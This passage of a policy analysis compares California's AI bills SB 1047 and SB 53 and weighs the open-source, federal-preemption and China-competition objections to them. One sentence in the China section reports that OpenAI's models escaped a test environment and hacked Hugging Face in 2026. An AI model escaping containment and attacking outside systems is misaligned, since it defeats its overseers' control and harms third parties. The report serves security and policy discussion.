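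The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and research bodies, asked for a veto, arguing that the bill would place "undue burdens" on open-source development. It predicted that startups would lose access to advanced models and depend more on proprietary ones. IBM and Meta launched the alliance, and Hugging Face was a founding member. Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, had also written to Newsom's staff and leading legislators in June. *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024) reported that Meta said the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI. Several advocates of open models therefore had ties to Meta, though Li and Ng made their cases separately.

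The economics of open release support the objection better than Li's article did. A company that hosts a model earns money from its users and can spend some of it on policing them. A company that gives its weights away earns nothing directly from most of the people who download them, but under SB 1047 it could have been liable for what any of them did. Open-source developers usually disclaim liability in their licences, but SB 1047 would have voided any such term for violations of the bill. The risk of liability might therefore have deterred a developer from publishing even a model it thought safe.

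Some opponents also concluded that the bill would hand control of AI to a few rich companies with closed models. The companies' behaviour gives this only limited support, because OpenAI and Google, which mainly sell access to hosted models, opposed the bill too. They evidently did not see it as a favour, though it might have given them an advantage over open rivals while imposing duties they disliked.

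### The dispute over the "kill switch"

Li's main evidence was the shutdown duty, which the committee called "a source of constant consternation for the open-source community". The Legislature rewrote the duty's scope twice.

| Version | What a "full shutdown" had to stop | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Before the June hearing | Copies and derivatives on computers held by the original developer or a cluster operator, except models obtained under a standard licence that nobody had negotiated | Probably exempt under the licence exception |
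| After the June hearing | Training, "a covered model", and derivatives the developer controlled | Probably exempt, but the wording was ambiguous |
| Final text | Training, and only those models and derivatives the developer controlled | Exempt |

The versions before June did not unambiguously require the developer to control the model, although Brookings says they did. Their wording also covered computers held by cluster operators, so it could have applied to a startup's copy running on rented machines. Only the licence exception protected that copy. The California Chamber of Commerce found the exception hard to interpret. The committee rewrote it and then assured the open-source community that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

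Lovely calls Li's claim about the kill switch false, and it would be false of the final text. But Li wrote before the August amendments, when the June wording was ambiguous enough to allow her reading. By the time Newsom decided, no version of her reading was plausible. The official-looking but partisan *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states plainly that developers need not be able to shut down open-weight copies held by others.

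SB 1047 did keep one small power to shut down other people's copies of a model. Operators of very large computing clusters would have had to be able to switch off models run by any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model, which is far more than a university class or an ordinary startup would have used.

### What the amendments left in place

Wiener said he valued open models and argued that the bill encouraged developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening those who release their models openly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that he cited the limit on the shutdown duty and the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning as examples of how he had listened to the open-source community.

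The $10 million threshold protected people who fine-tune models, but it could leave the original developer responsible for a heavily modified model. This would happen if computing became cheap enough for a fine-tuning project to pass the compute threshold for less than $10 million.

Neither the compute threshold nor the cost threshold helped much with deliberate misuse, because someone who removes a model's safeguards for $2.50 falls far below both. The committee had raised this problem in June, noting that the original developer would have to guarantee a model's safety through further training equal to nearly a third of the original compute. It wrote, "It is not clear that this is possible." The final text softened the duty from reasonable assurance to reasonable care but still applied it to modified copies.

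The California Legislature's final text also applied the ban on unreasonably risky releases to derivatives. It required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a derivative's actions to that derivative, which is hard once anyone can freely alter the model.

Courts would often have compared an open-weight developer's safety protocol with those of companies that host their models and can monitor users and correct mistakes after release. The bill gave courts no guidance on how to allow for this difference. An open-weight developer could have taken every possible precaution before release and still looked careless compared with a competitor that had more control.

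The bill's exclusions limited this liability. The exclusion for information available elsewhere did not apply if the only other source was another covered model. According to the section-by-section summary, judges deciding whether a developer had materially enabled a harm would ask whether the attacker could have done the same harm without the developer's help. A model that was harmless even without its safeguards would have passed this test easily. In June 2024, the most advanced models used only about a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold, so the bill would not have restricted the open models that students and startups were already using.

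Defenders of the bill saw the remaining pressure on open release as intentional. In their view, the state should want a developer to reconsider publishing a model that could help someone kill thousands of people and whose safeguards can be removed in under an hour. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, wrote in Fortune (2024), nine days after Li's article appeared there, that the bill was a "positive and reasonable step" that would encourage research on AI safety. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions, but added that this mattered only where existing negligence law did not already lead to the same result.

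The two sides disagreed mostly about the risks of wrongly withholding a model and of wrongly publishing one. A developer can't know in advance what a court will consider unreasonable, so it may withhold a model that would have done no harm. Li and Ng thought such losses would be common and the danger speculative. The bill's supporters thought the losses would be few, since the bill covered only the largest models. They also thought wrongly publishing a model was worse, because a developer can publish withheld weights later but can't withdraw published ones. This last point seems right to the extent that the danger is real. Still, nobody had measured how many safe releases the bill would prevent, and Li's warning about universities depended on that number.

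Her warning was weaker as a claim about universities' own models. She conceded that academic models fell below the thresholds, but feared that they might exceed them if governments invested more in university research. Exceeding them would have required computing worth more than $100 million for a single model. The bill also defined a "person" with duties by listing private bodies and "any other nongovernmental organization", so a public university might not have counted as a developer. Students who only downloaded a model would have had no duties.

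### Publishing weights under SB 53

SB 53 largely removes this problem. AGORA's copy of the law defines "deploy" to include making a model available for modification or copying, so a developer that publishes weights must also publish a transparency report. But the law doesn't ban any release or require the developer to be able to shut a model down. The developer's framework has to cover security only for "unreleased" model weights, which implies that the Legislature expected developers to release others.

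| For a developer that publishes weights | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Can it release a model that poses an unreasonable risk? | No | Yes, with disclosure, unless its own framework rules this out |
| Must it test for what others could do by modifying the model? | Yes | No specific duty |
| Is it responsible for copies that others fine-tune? | Yes, unless they pass both thresholds | The law does not say |
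| When must it report incidents? | Within 72 hours, for the model and derivatives it controls | Within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident |

A large developer's own promises could still limit its choices. If its framework says that it will not publish a model with certain dangerous capabilities, it must either comply or change the framework and publish a justification. Incident reporting is also less useful for open models. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model may find out late or never. The law also doesn't settle whether a copy modified by someone else is still one of the developer's models.

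Meta called the new law "a positive step" towards "balanced AI regulation", according to Tech Policy Press. The United States Studies Centre describes this as soft support and says Meta still warned against a patchwork of state laws. That objection is about which government should regulate, and it would apply equally to closed models. In September 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection named five opponents of the bill, all of them general business or technology groups and none an organisation for open-source developers. Their silence is weak evidence that they had no objection, since a small group may not follow every bill, but open-source advocates had been among the loudest critics of SB 1047 a year before.

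### Its effect on the texts and on the veto

The open-source objection shaped the text of SB 1047. The changes to the shutdown duty are good evidence, because they barely helped companies with closed models, which control all their copies anyway. The committee also cited the open-source community's alarm as its reason for revisiting the definition. The final bill gave that community a seat on the Board of Frontier Models, and SB 53 requires the state to consider the community's views in the yearly review of definitions.

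When Newsom was considering a veto, the AI Alliance wrote that its concerns from May "remain". It gave no details, so it's hard to tell whether the group had studied the amendments. Its position could still have been sincere, because the amendments had fixed the shutdown duty but left open-weight developers responsible for dangerous derivatives. That responsibility was the larger deterrent to publishing a model.

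The objection about open release less clearly explains the larger differences between SB 1047 and SB 53. Wiener calls SB 1047 a liability law and SB 53 a transparency law, according to the United States Studies Centre. SB 53 dropped the duty of care and the ban on risky releases. This helped open-weight developers, but it also helped every closed developer, and the closed developers had lobbied against the same provisions for their own reasons.

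The evidence that this objection led to the veto is mixed. At Dreamforce, Newsom said he feared a chilling effect "particularly in the open source community", Covington & Burling report, but he left this out of his veto message. The Legislature had already limited the shutdown duty before he spoke, so he was either thinking of the remaining liability or repeating a complaint about an older version of the bill. His veto message was also hard to reconcile with a wish to protect open models. He wanted rules that would not overlook small, specialised models, which individuals can most easily run, modify and share. Such rules could have burdened far more open-source developers than SB 1047.

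Newsom may well have wanted to protect open release and publicly given a different reason for his veto. SB 53 leaves developers free to publish their models, which fits that explanation, but it fits equally well if he wanted lighter duties for the whole industry. The objection's effect is therefore much easier to see in the wording of the bills than in his veto of SB 1047.

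## The objection that safety rules belong to the federal government

Meta's remaining complaint about SB 53 is that it would add to a patchwork of state laws. That complaint is about which government should write the rules, not what they should require, so a company can make it and still want strict rules from Congress. In 2024 several senior members of Newsom's own Democratic Party argued that California should leave the subject to Washington.

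### The letters of August 2024

Zoe Lofgren, a member of Congress from San Jose, was then the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, which has jurisdiction over AI. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August in a letter that House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published. She complained that the science of AI safety was immature, that SB 1047 relied on federal guidance that did not exist, and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes. She did not yet argue that AI safety regulation belonged to Congress.

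On 15 August she and seven other California Democrats urged Newsom to veto the bill. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) lists the others as Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Pelosi joined them a day later. In her office's *Pelosi Statement in Opposition to California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), she called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". She said Congress was still working out what standards to set, and pointed to a bipartisan House task force led by two Californians, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Jay Obernolte.

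Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) made the claim about jurisdiction explicit on 19 August, in a letter to the speaker of the state Assembly. They noted that they had often defended California laws against preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, including its privacy laws and its exemptions under clean air law. But they thought the federal interest in AI was substantial enough for the state to defer to Congress. They gave three reasons:

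- The federal government would have to negotiate any international rules on AI.
- California could not stop a developer in another state from publishing a dangerous model, which Californians could then download.
- Federal controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would do more good than controls on models.

OpenAI (2024) gave the fullest version in a letter to Wiener two days later. It argued that the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is a matter of national security, and that the expertise to manage it is in federal bodies such as the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. It said that competition among states for the same few experts would weaken every agency. It wanted one national framework instead of "a patchwork of state laws", partly to help the country compete with China. States would still handle narrower subjects, such as deepfakes and bias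 in hiring.

The argument about expertise is the most persuasive of these. A state attorney general would find it hard to judge a company's tests of whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, especially if some of the relevant knowledge is secret. The argument about downloads is weaker, because Congress cannot stop a developer abroad from publishing a model either. The patchwork was also hypothetical in 2024, when SB 1047 had no similar state law to conflict with. A year later, Representative Doris Matsui still called SB 53 "first-of-its-kind" in *Matsui Letter Opposing AI Moratorium and Proposed AI Preemption Executive Order* (2025).

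### Wiener's reply about Congress

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener (2024) told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology law "since computers used floppy disks to share data". He said that Congress had not legislated on data privacy or net neutrality and had done little about harm from social media, while California had acted on all three. He answered her point about missing guidance by noting that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, had just published a detailed draft on the misuse of powerful models. He also argued that a legislature that waits for complete clarity will never act.

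Responding to OpenAI's letter, Wiener agreed that "ideally Congress would handle this" but doubted that it would (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, 2024). He named two supporters of the bill with national security experience, a retired Air Force general and a former assistant secretary of defense. He also said that OpenAI had not criticised any provision of the bill, which was nearly true. OpenAI objected to giving the attorney general and a new state board responsibility for weapons risks, but did not object to the duties to test models or to be able to shut them down.

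The two sides therefore disagreed partly about whether the federal government would act. Lofgren welcomed the veto, saying "Congress and the Administration are both moving on AI governance" (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, 2024). The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation soon wrote to Pelosi and other members of Congress who had sought the veto, urging them to pass national safeguards, beginning with the whistleblower protections they had praised in SB 1047 (MacKenzie, *ARI Urges California Members to Lead on AI Following SB 1047 Veto*).

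Wiener's prediction has held up so far. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that by September 2026, two years after the veto, 11 AI bills had cleared a House committee but none had reached the House floor. Obernolte, who had written much of the package, called the process "frustratingly slow".

### What Newsom accepted and what he rejected

This objection fails the test of stated reasons more clearly than any other, because Newsom's veto message expressly rejects it.

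The congressional letters could still have influenced Newsom through their other arguments. In her first letter, Lofgren said she supported rules "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same words in his veto message, where he praised the guidance that the federal AI Safety Institute was preparing. Lofgren also wrote that AI safety science was in its infancy, and Newsom called the technology "still in its infancy". The shared wording suggests that he found her argument about evidence more useful than her later one about jurisdiction, though it doesn't prove that his staff worked from her letter, since both phrases are common in policy writing. Public requests from Pelosi and eight other Democrats may also have made a veto politically easier, whatever reasons they gave.

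A year later, in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, Newsom (2025) justified state action partly by the absence of national AI safety standards. But he accepted more of the federal case than he had in 2024. He wrote that oversight of AI safety, particularly where it touches national security, "involves joint work with the federal government". He wanted the Legislature to align state law with any standards from Congress or a federal agency that matched or exceeded SB 53, so that companies would not face duplicate or conflicting duties, but he did not offer to do the same for weaker standards.

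The objection weakened between the two decisions because California had less federal work to defer to. In 2024 OpenAI could point to President Biden's executive order on AI and to a Safety Institute that was writing guidance. By September 2025 a new administration favoured lighter regulation. Newsom had said he disagreed with the objection, so the change probably mattered less to him than it would have to a governor who had vetoed SB 1047 out of deference to Washington.

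### The federal pathway in SB 53

SB 53 partly accommodates the objection in its rules on incident reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. A developer can then tell the office that it will follow the federal requirements instead. Complying with them fulfills its state duty to report, but breaking them also violates state law. This spares companies a second report, but the state could lose direct notice of incidents because the federal rule doesn't have to require reports to California.

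In a 2025 letter, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers that comply with federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules. *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers* mentions the letter as an example of the industry's belief that states should leave AI to the federal government. SB 53 does not accept European compliance as a substitute for its own requirements, and it accepts federal compliance only for incident reports. A large developer would still have to publish a safety framework and transparency reports under state law, whatever it had agreed with a federal agency.

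Even so, Matsui quotes OpenAI as "pleased" that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government". A company opposed to state regulation on principle would have had little reason to praise such a narrow concession. OpenAI's reaction suggests that it cared at least as much about duplicate duties and how burdensome the rules were as about who wrote them, although it may have been making the best of a law that had already passed.

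### Federal attempts to stop state laws

While California was writing SB 53, some members of Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. The largest attempt was a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, attached to a federal budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025. A week later, Wiener added the main duties on frontier developers to SB 53. If the moratorium had passed, California might have been unable to enforce those duties until 2035.

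The table lists the main federal steps. Most of the details come from two 2026 Broadband Breakfast articles, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* and *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) is the source for the failed addition to the defence bill.

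| Date | Federal step | Intended effect on state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Moratorium in the budget bill | No enforcement for ten years | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| Late 2025 | Addition to the annual defence bill | Another attempt at preemption | Failed |
| 11 December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | Lawsuits against states, and loss of some broadband money | Cannot itself repeal a state law |
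| 20 March 2026 | White House legislative framework | Asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Not a law |
| 4 June 2026 | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | No state rules on how developers build models, for three years | Authors split it into separate bills |
| 1 July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement | Treats laws like Colorado's as preempted where they conflict with federal regulation | Commission sought public comment |
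| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | No new state duties on disclosure, audits or incident reports | One of its two authors is rewriting it |

The executive order directed the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving money from a federal broadband programme for purposes other than building networks. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws. In practice, the order seems consistent with this view, since it relies on lawsuits and funding instead of declaring the laws void.

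Such pressure can still influence states without a court ruling. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. The state replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled, and EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may not have caused the change, because Governor Polis had long preferred a federal approach.

Utah is a closer comparison for California. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, proposed a bill, HB 286, with the same compute threshold, $500 million revenue test and 15-day deadline for incident reports as SB 53. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and called it "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without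 dissent, but it died in the Senate. It also had child protection rules that SB 53 lacks, so the White House may have objected to more than the shared provisions. Still, the letter suggests that the administration would oppose a disclosure law much like California's, as well as laws that impose heavy duties.

### Whether any of this has touched SB 53

No federal statute had displaced SB 53 by early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's account of the year's disputes described a court ruling on the task force's or the Trade Commission's theory as still to come. It mentions lawsuits over Colorado's law but none over SB 53, though it covers only the main disputes and may omit some cases. California could also lose broadband funding under the executive order if the administration classed the state's AI laws as onerous.

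The bills in Congress would affect SB 53 more directly. The law firm DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the June draft could preempt the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, the three states that had passed them. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who wrote the draft with Obernolte, said it would "federalize" those laws, according to Saxena. The draft would have replaced them with similar federal duties. Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) notes that the draft applied to frontier developers with at least $500 million in revenue, the same figure as in SB 53. But both the freeze on state laws and the federal transparency and audit duties would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle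 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

The narrower FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). The word "new" might spare duties that SB 53 already imposes, although a court would probably have to decide. The act would more clearly stop California from strengthening SB 53, for example by restoring the independent audits that Wiener removed in September 2025.

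That loss would matter less if Congress passed the rest of the bill. The FRONTIER Act would require independent reviews of frontier developers and let the federal government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 gives California neither power. Penalties under the federal bill could reach $10 million per violation per day. The 2025 moratorium, by contrast, would have removed state rules without replacing them. In Route Fifty's *California senator dings 'ham handed' approach to AI preemption* (2026), Wiener called it "absurd" for Congress to refuse to act and also forbid the states to act.

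### Whether the objectors supported federal rules

The members of Congress who opposed SB 1047 differed in how consistently they acted on their argument for federal rules. Scott Peters was the most consistent. He signed the 2024 letter, backed the June 2026 draft and is one of six sponsors of the FRONTIER Act in LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, he said he preferred uniform standards to "a fifty-state patchwork". None of the letter's other signers sponsors the bill, but Eshoo and Cárdenas had left Congress by then, and a member can support a bill without sponsoring it.

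The task force that Pelosi had offered as an alternative to SB 1047 also produced less agreement than she implied. Obernolte, one of its leaders, co-wrote the June draft, but Lieu, the other, was among the House Democrats who said the draft could not serve "as the basis for productive dialogue". People who agree that Congress should regulate frontier AI can still disagree about how far it should displace the states.

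Pelosi had not always wanted states to wait for the federal government. In September 2018 she appeared with Wiener to support his state net neutrality bill and praised his leadership (Office of Nancy Pelosi, *Pelosi Remarks at Press Conference in Support of California Senate Bill*, 2018). Her two positions aren't necessarily inconsistent, because biological weapons are more of a federal concern than internet service. But a state net neutrality law also adds to a patchwork of state laws, so concern about a patchwork cannot have been enough on its own to make her oppose SB 1047. The same difficulty applies to Lofgren and Eshoo, who defended California's privacy laws.

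OpenAI told Wiener that it had endorsed three federal bills: one backing the Safety Institute, one widening access to research computing and one supporting AI education. As OpenAI described them, none would have required a developer to test a model or report an incident, so they were no substitute for SB 1047. The company also cited voluntary commitments to the White House, which nobody could enforce.

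OpenAI later took a firmer position, calling for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September 2026, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This is consistent with its 2024 letter having been sincere, though it came two years after the veto. Support for a particular bill with penalties would be better evidence of sincerity than support for rules in general.

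Twenty days later, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed an accord with President Trump, which the Associated Press covered in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord has no legal force, so it doesn't displace state law, and the public can't enforce it if a company violates it. OpenAI had asked for binding national rules, but two years after the veto the White House had produced another set of voluntary promises.

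### The continuing threat to state law

The patchwork of state AI laws is less hypothetical than it was in 2024. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which had opposed SB 53 unless Wiener amended it further, counted 131 state laws on all kinds of AI issues enacted in 2025, according to Broadband Breakfast. The group also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but that estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

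At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, the group's president, Matt Schruers, gave examples of conflicting state rules. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that his examples included laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. This conflict is a real difficulty for companies, but it comes from online safety law. Rules for frontier models have so far been more alike, since Utah's bill and the federal proposals reused California's thresholds.

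Fiefia defended state laws in the same debate, but he thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states kept authority over subjects such as fraud and children's safety. OpenAI had proposed a similar division in 2024. Fiefia had still written a frontier bill himself, because Congress had not acted.

The November 2026 elections made a sweeping ban on state laws less likely by giving Democrats majorities in both houses of Congress from January. Trahan then began to rewrite the FRONTIER Act so that it would preempt only state laws weaker than the federal standard. This would largely satisfy the condition in Newsom's signing message, though somebody would have to decide which law is stricter when each is stricter on some points. Obernolte had not accepted the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,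 2026). At the December debate, Butler did not expect any AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time.

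## The objection that rules would help China

In its August 2024 letter, OpenAI argued for federal rules partly because a clear federal framework would help the United States keep its "competitive advantage against countries like China". But a strict federal law could slow American developers even more than a Californian one, since they couldn't avoid it by moving to another state. The worry about China is therefore a separate objection from the preference for federal over state rules. It concerns how much any American government should demand of developers who have a close foreign rival.

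### Three claims in the letters of 2024

Opponents of SB 1047 often combined three claims about competition. They said California would lose companies to other places, the United States would lose its lead to China, and people would turn to foreign models, which in practice mostly meant Chinese open-weight ones. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a company that moves from San Francisco to Austin is a loss to California but not to the United States, and a startup that builds on a Chinese model may not move at all.

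The most common claim was that companies would leave California. OpenAI wrote that engineers and entrepreneurs would leave the state "in search of greater opportunity elsewhere". Lofgren's first letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California, as Meta had recently done with one of its models in Europe.

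Andreessen Horowitz made the claim about the national lead most directly, writing that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" with the most advanced American models and that this was "the worst time to be introducing unproven and arbitrary burdens". Lofgren and Eshoo agreed that the United States was ahead of China but called its lead "by no means guaranteed". A coalition of 14 trade groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) told Newsom that the bill "opens the door for other countries to dominate the future of AI". It added that those countries might not follow California's rules, but it didn't name any.

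Few opponents made the claim about foreign models in 2024. Two technology trade associations, SIIA and CTA, came closest in their letter *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), where they said the bill would reduce safety by "directing users to less safe foreign models". They did not name China and gave no evidence that the foreign models were less safe.

Readers understandably treated the warnings about other states and about foreign competition as one argument, because opponents presented them together. Andreessen Horowitz warned of losing developers to "other states and countries—including China". Chamber of Progress' campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, shows the trade group's own warning that other states would "fill the void" beside another group's warning about America's global leadership.

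The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked for a veto without mentioning China, and so did eight groups in a joint letter published by NetChoice (2024). The groups' cautionary example was Europe, which they said had regulated its way out of a vibrant technology sector.

### Leaving California and losing the lead

The claims about California's companies and America's lead are hard to combine because they depend on opposite assumptions about whether SB 1047 would reach developers outside the state. If the bill would not reach them, as Andreessen Horowitz argued, a company could escape it by moving to Texas, and the country would lose little beyond the disruption of the move. If it would reach them, as Wiener argued, a company would gain nothing by moving, but the bill would burden nearly every leading American developer, which is what someone worried about China should fear.

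Both losses would occur if developers moved to China. Andreessen Horowitz raised that possibility but gave no example of a developer considering it. Its examples of companies leaving California were Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters to other American states or built large sites there.

The trade coalition also said SB 1047 might send business abroad by driving large customers away from American cloud providers, because the bill would have required cluster operators to collect information about those customers. This prediction is more specific than most in the letters, but SB 53 dropped that requirement.

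### Why a small delay might matter

The objection is strongest if the race is close and time is scarce, even if companies stay and the duties cost little. The company with the best model attracts the most customers, and their money pays for the next model. A developer can also use its newest model to help build the one after it. An early lead therefore tends to grow, and a country that loses it may not get it back.

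Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one, and that a law delays each new American model by a month. If developers can work on the next model during that month, the lead falls to five months and stays there. If each delay also postpones work on the next model, the lead shrinks by a month with each model and is gone by the sixth.

SB 1047 could have caused some delay of this more serious kind. Developers would have had to assess a model's dangers before using it for most purposes, even inside the company. A company that wanted its new model to write code for the next one would have had to wait for the assessment. The more a company relies on its own models for research, the more this wait would slow its research. SB 53 does not require such a wait.

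Events in 2026 gave some support to the view that serious precautions take time. After OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the company strengthened its security. It said the new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" and needed a meaningful amount of computing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI chose those safeguards itself, and they may go well beyond anything SB 1047 would have required. But the reported delays make it harder to argue that a developer can always take reasonable care with almost no delay.

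### The reply: light duties that also bind foreign developers

Supporters answered that SB 1047's duties were light for a company spending more than $100 million on computing for one model. Senator Scott Wiener repeated in his reply to OpenAI that large developers had already promised to test their models. If developers would have run the tests anyway, the law would have delayed them very little.

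The two sides probably disagreed most about whether companies should have to keep that promise when doing so put them at a disadvantage. A company that has only promised to test its models can cut the testing short when a Chinese rival is about to overtake it. A legal duty would prevent this. People who fear losing the race want companies to keep that freedom, while supporters of the bill wanted to remove it because companies are most tempted to take risks when the race is close.

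Some American developers also faced similar duties elsewhere. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act applies to developers wherever they are based and has special rules for models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. In August 2025 OpenAI said it would sign the EU's code of practice, which it said already contained requirements similar to many that California was considering. A company that had done this work for Europe would have had less work to do for SB 53.

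China also has binding rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, according to Chun and colleagues. *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II*, an article in the newsletter Accountable AI, accepted that competition with China was a legitimate concern but argued that Chinese regulators were more likely to copy SB 1047 than China was to overtake the United States because of it. This was a guess, and the veto prevented anyone from testing it. China's rules also don't show that its developers face an equal burden, because they cover particular uses of AI and, according to Chun and colleagues, local officials mainly check that the results fit socialist ideology.

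Wiener read SB 1047 as giving a Chinese company that sold a large enough model to Californians the same duties as an American one. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the bill singled out American companies, but it is much less convincing in practice. A Chinese developer can publish a model's weights without having staff, property or customers in California, so the attorney general would have trouble collecting a fine. SB 53's civil penalty has a revenue test, so it would not apply to a small foreign company with a powerful model. Neither bill would cover an efficient foreign model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

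### Whether people would switch to Chinese open models

Chinese open-weight models were already strong when the Legislature was considering SB 1047. *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published in June 2024, lists Meta's Llama 3 among the best open models in the world, but says its main competitors, the Chinese models Qwen 2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, are generally stronger. This supports part of the claim, because a startup that lost access to new American open models could have turned to good Chinese ones.

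It also shows that Chinese developers had reached this position without SB 1047. The open models of mid-2024 were well below the bill's compute threshold, so SB 1047 would have pushed people towards Chinese models only if American developers had withheld larger models because of the bill and Chinese developers had published comparable ones. SB 53 makes this much less likely because it does not ban any release.

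People who worry about China also have a reason to dislike open release, because Chinese developers can download the weights an American company publishes and build on them. OpenAI hinted at this in its 2024 letter when it said that the balance between open and closed models was linked to export controls and should be left to federal authorities. Rivalry with China can therefore justify either encouraging American companies to publish their weights, so that the world builds on their models, or restricting publication.

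### Protecting models from theft

A lead in AI is also easier to lose by theft than by delay. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without paying for the training. If the best American model is six months ahead, one theft could wipe out that lead.

SB 1047's security duties would have covered theft by the most skilled and best-funded attackers, such as foreign governments. Companies already have good commercial reasons to guard their model weights, but they may spend less on security than the national interest requires, because they bear only their own losses from a theft, not the harm to national security. Wiener argued that the bill's testing requirements "can only strengthen our national security".

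SB 53 does less to prevent theft. It sets no minimum security standard, and developers have to report a theft only if it leads to death or injury, so a foreign government could steal a model without California finding out. The amendment that narrowed this reporting duty made the law less useful against China. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require stronger cybersecurity while developers are training and testing their models.

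### What Newsom said about competition

Newsom did not mention China in his message vetoing SB 1047 or in his message signing SB 53 a year later. The only race he described in the veto message was between lawmakers and technology ("as we race to regulate a technology still in its infancy"), and he raised national security only to reject the view that California had no role in it. In the signing message, he wrote that SB 53 would help the state protect national security.

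Newsom talked instead about California's position. "I want to maintain our dominance," he said at Dreamforce, according to the Los Angeles Times, and the remarks Bloomberg reported from the same event were about the state's competitiveness. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Office of the Governor of California, 2025) has a section on "California's AI dominance", which says the state had 15.7% of American job postings in AI in 2024, compared with 8.8% for Texas and 5.8% for New York. The announcement's closest reference to the national contest is a remark by Newsom's three experts about "keeping America at the forefront of technology".

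The claim about companies leaving California therefore matches what Newsom said, but the claims about America's lead and Chinese models do not. His silence on China, like his silence on open source, is weak evidence that the argument didn't sway him, because a governor may speak about his state and leave China to the president. But the China argument would obviously have been useful to him politically in 2024, when many of his allies were angry about the veto, and he gave other reasons.

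The amendments are even weaker evidence about this objection. The letters that raised foreign competition in 2024 included no proposed wording to address it, whereas Anthropic did propose wording to address its own complaints. Wiener could respond only by making the duties lighter, which also addressed the objections about startups, open release and liability. The trade coalition called the bill "broken at its core", so a concession on competition probably would not have won its support.

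### DeepSeek's R1 and the signing of SB 53

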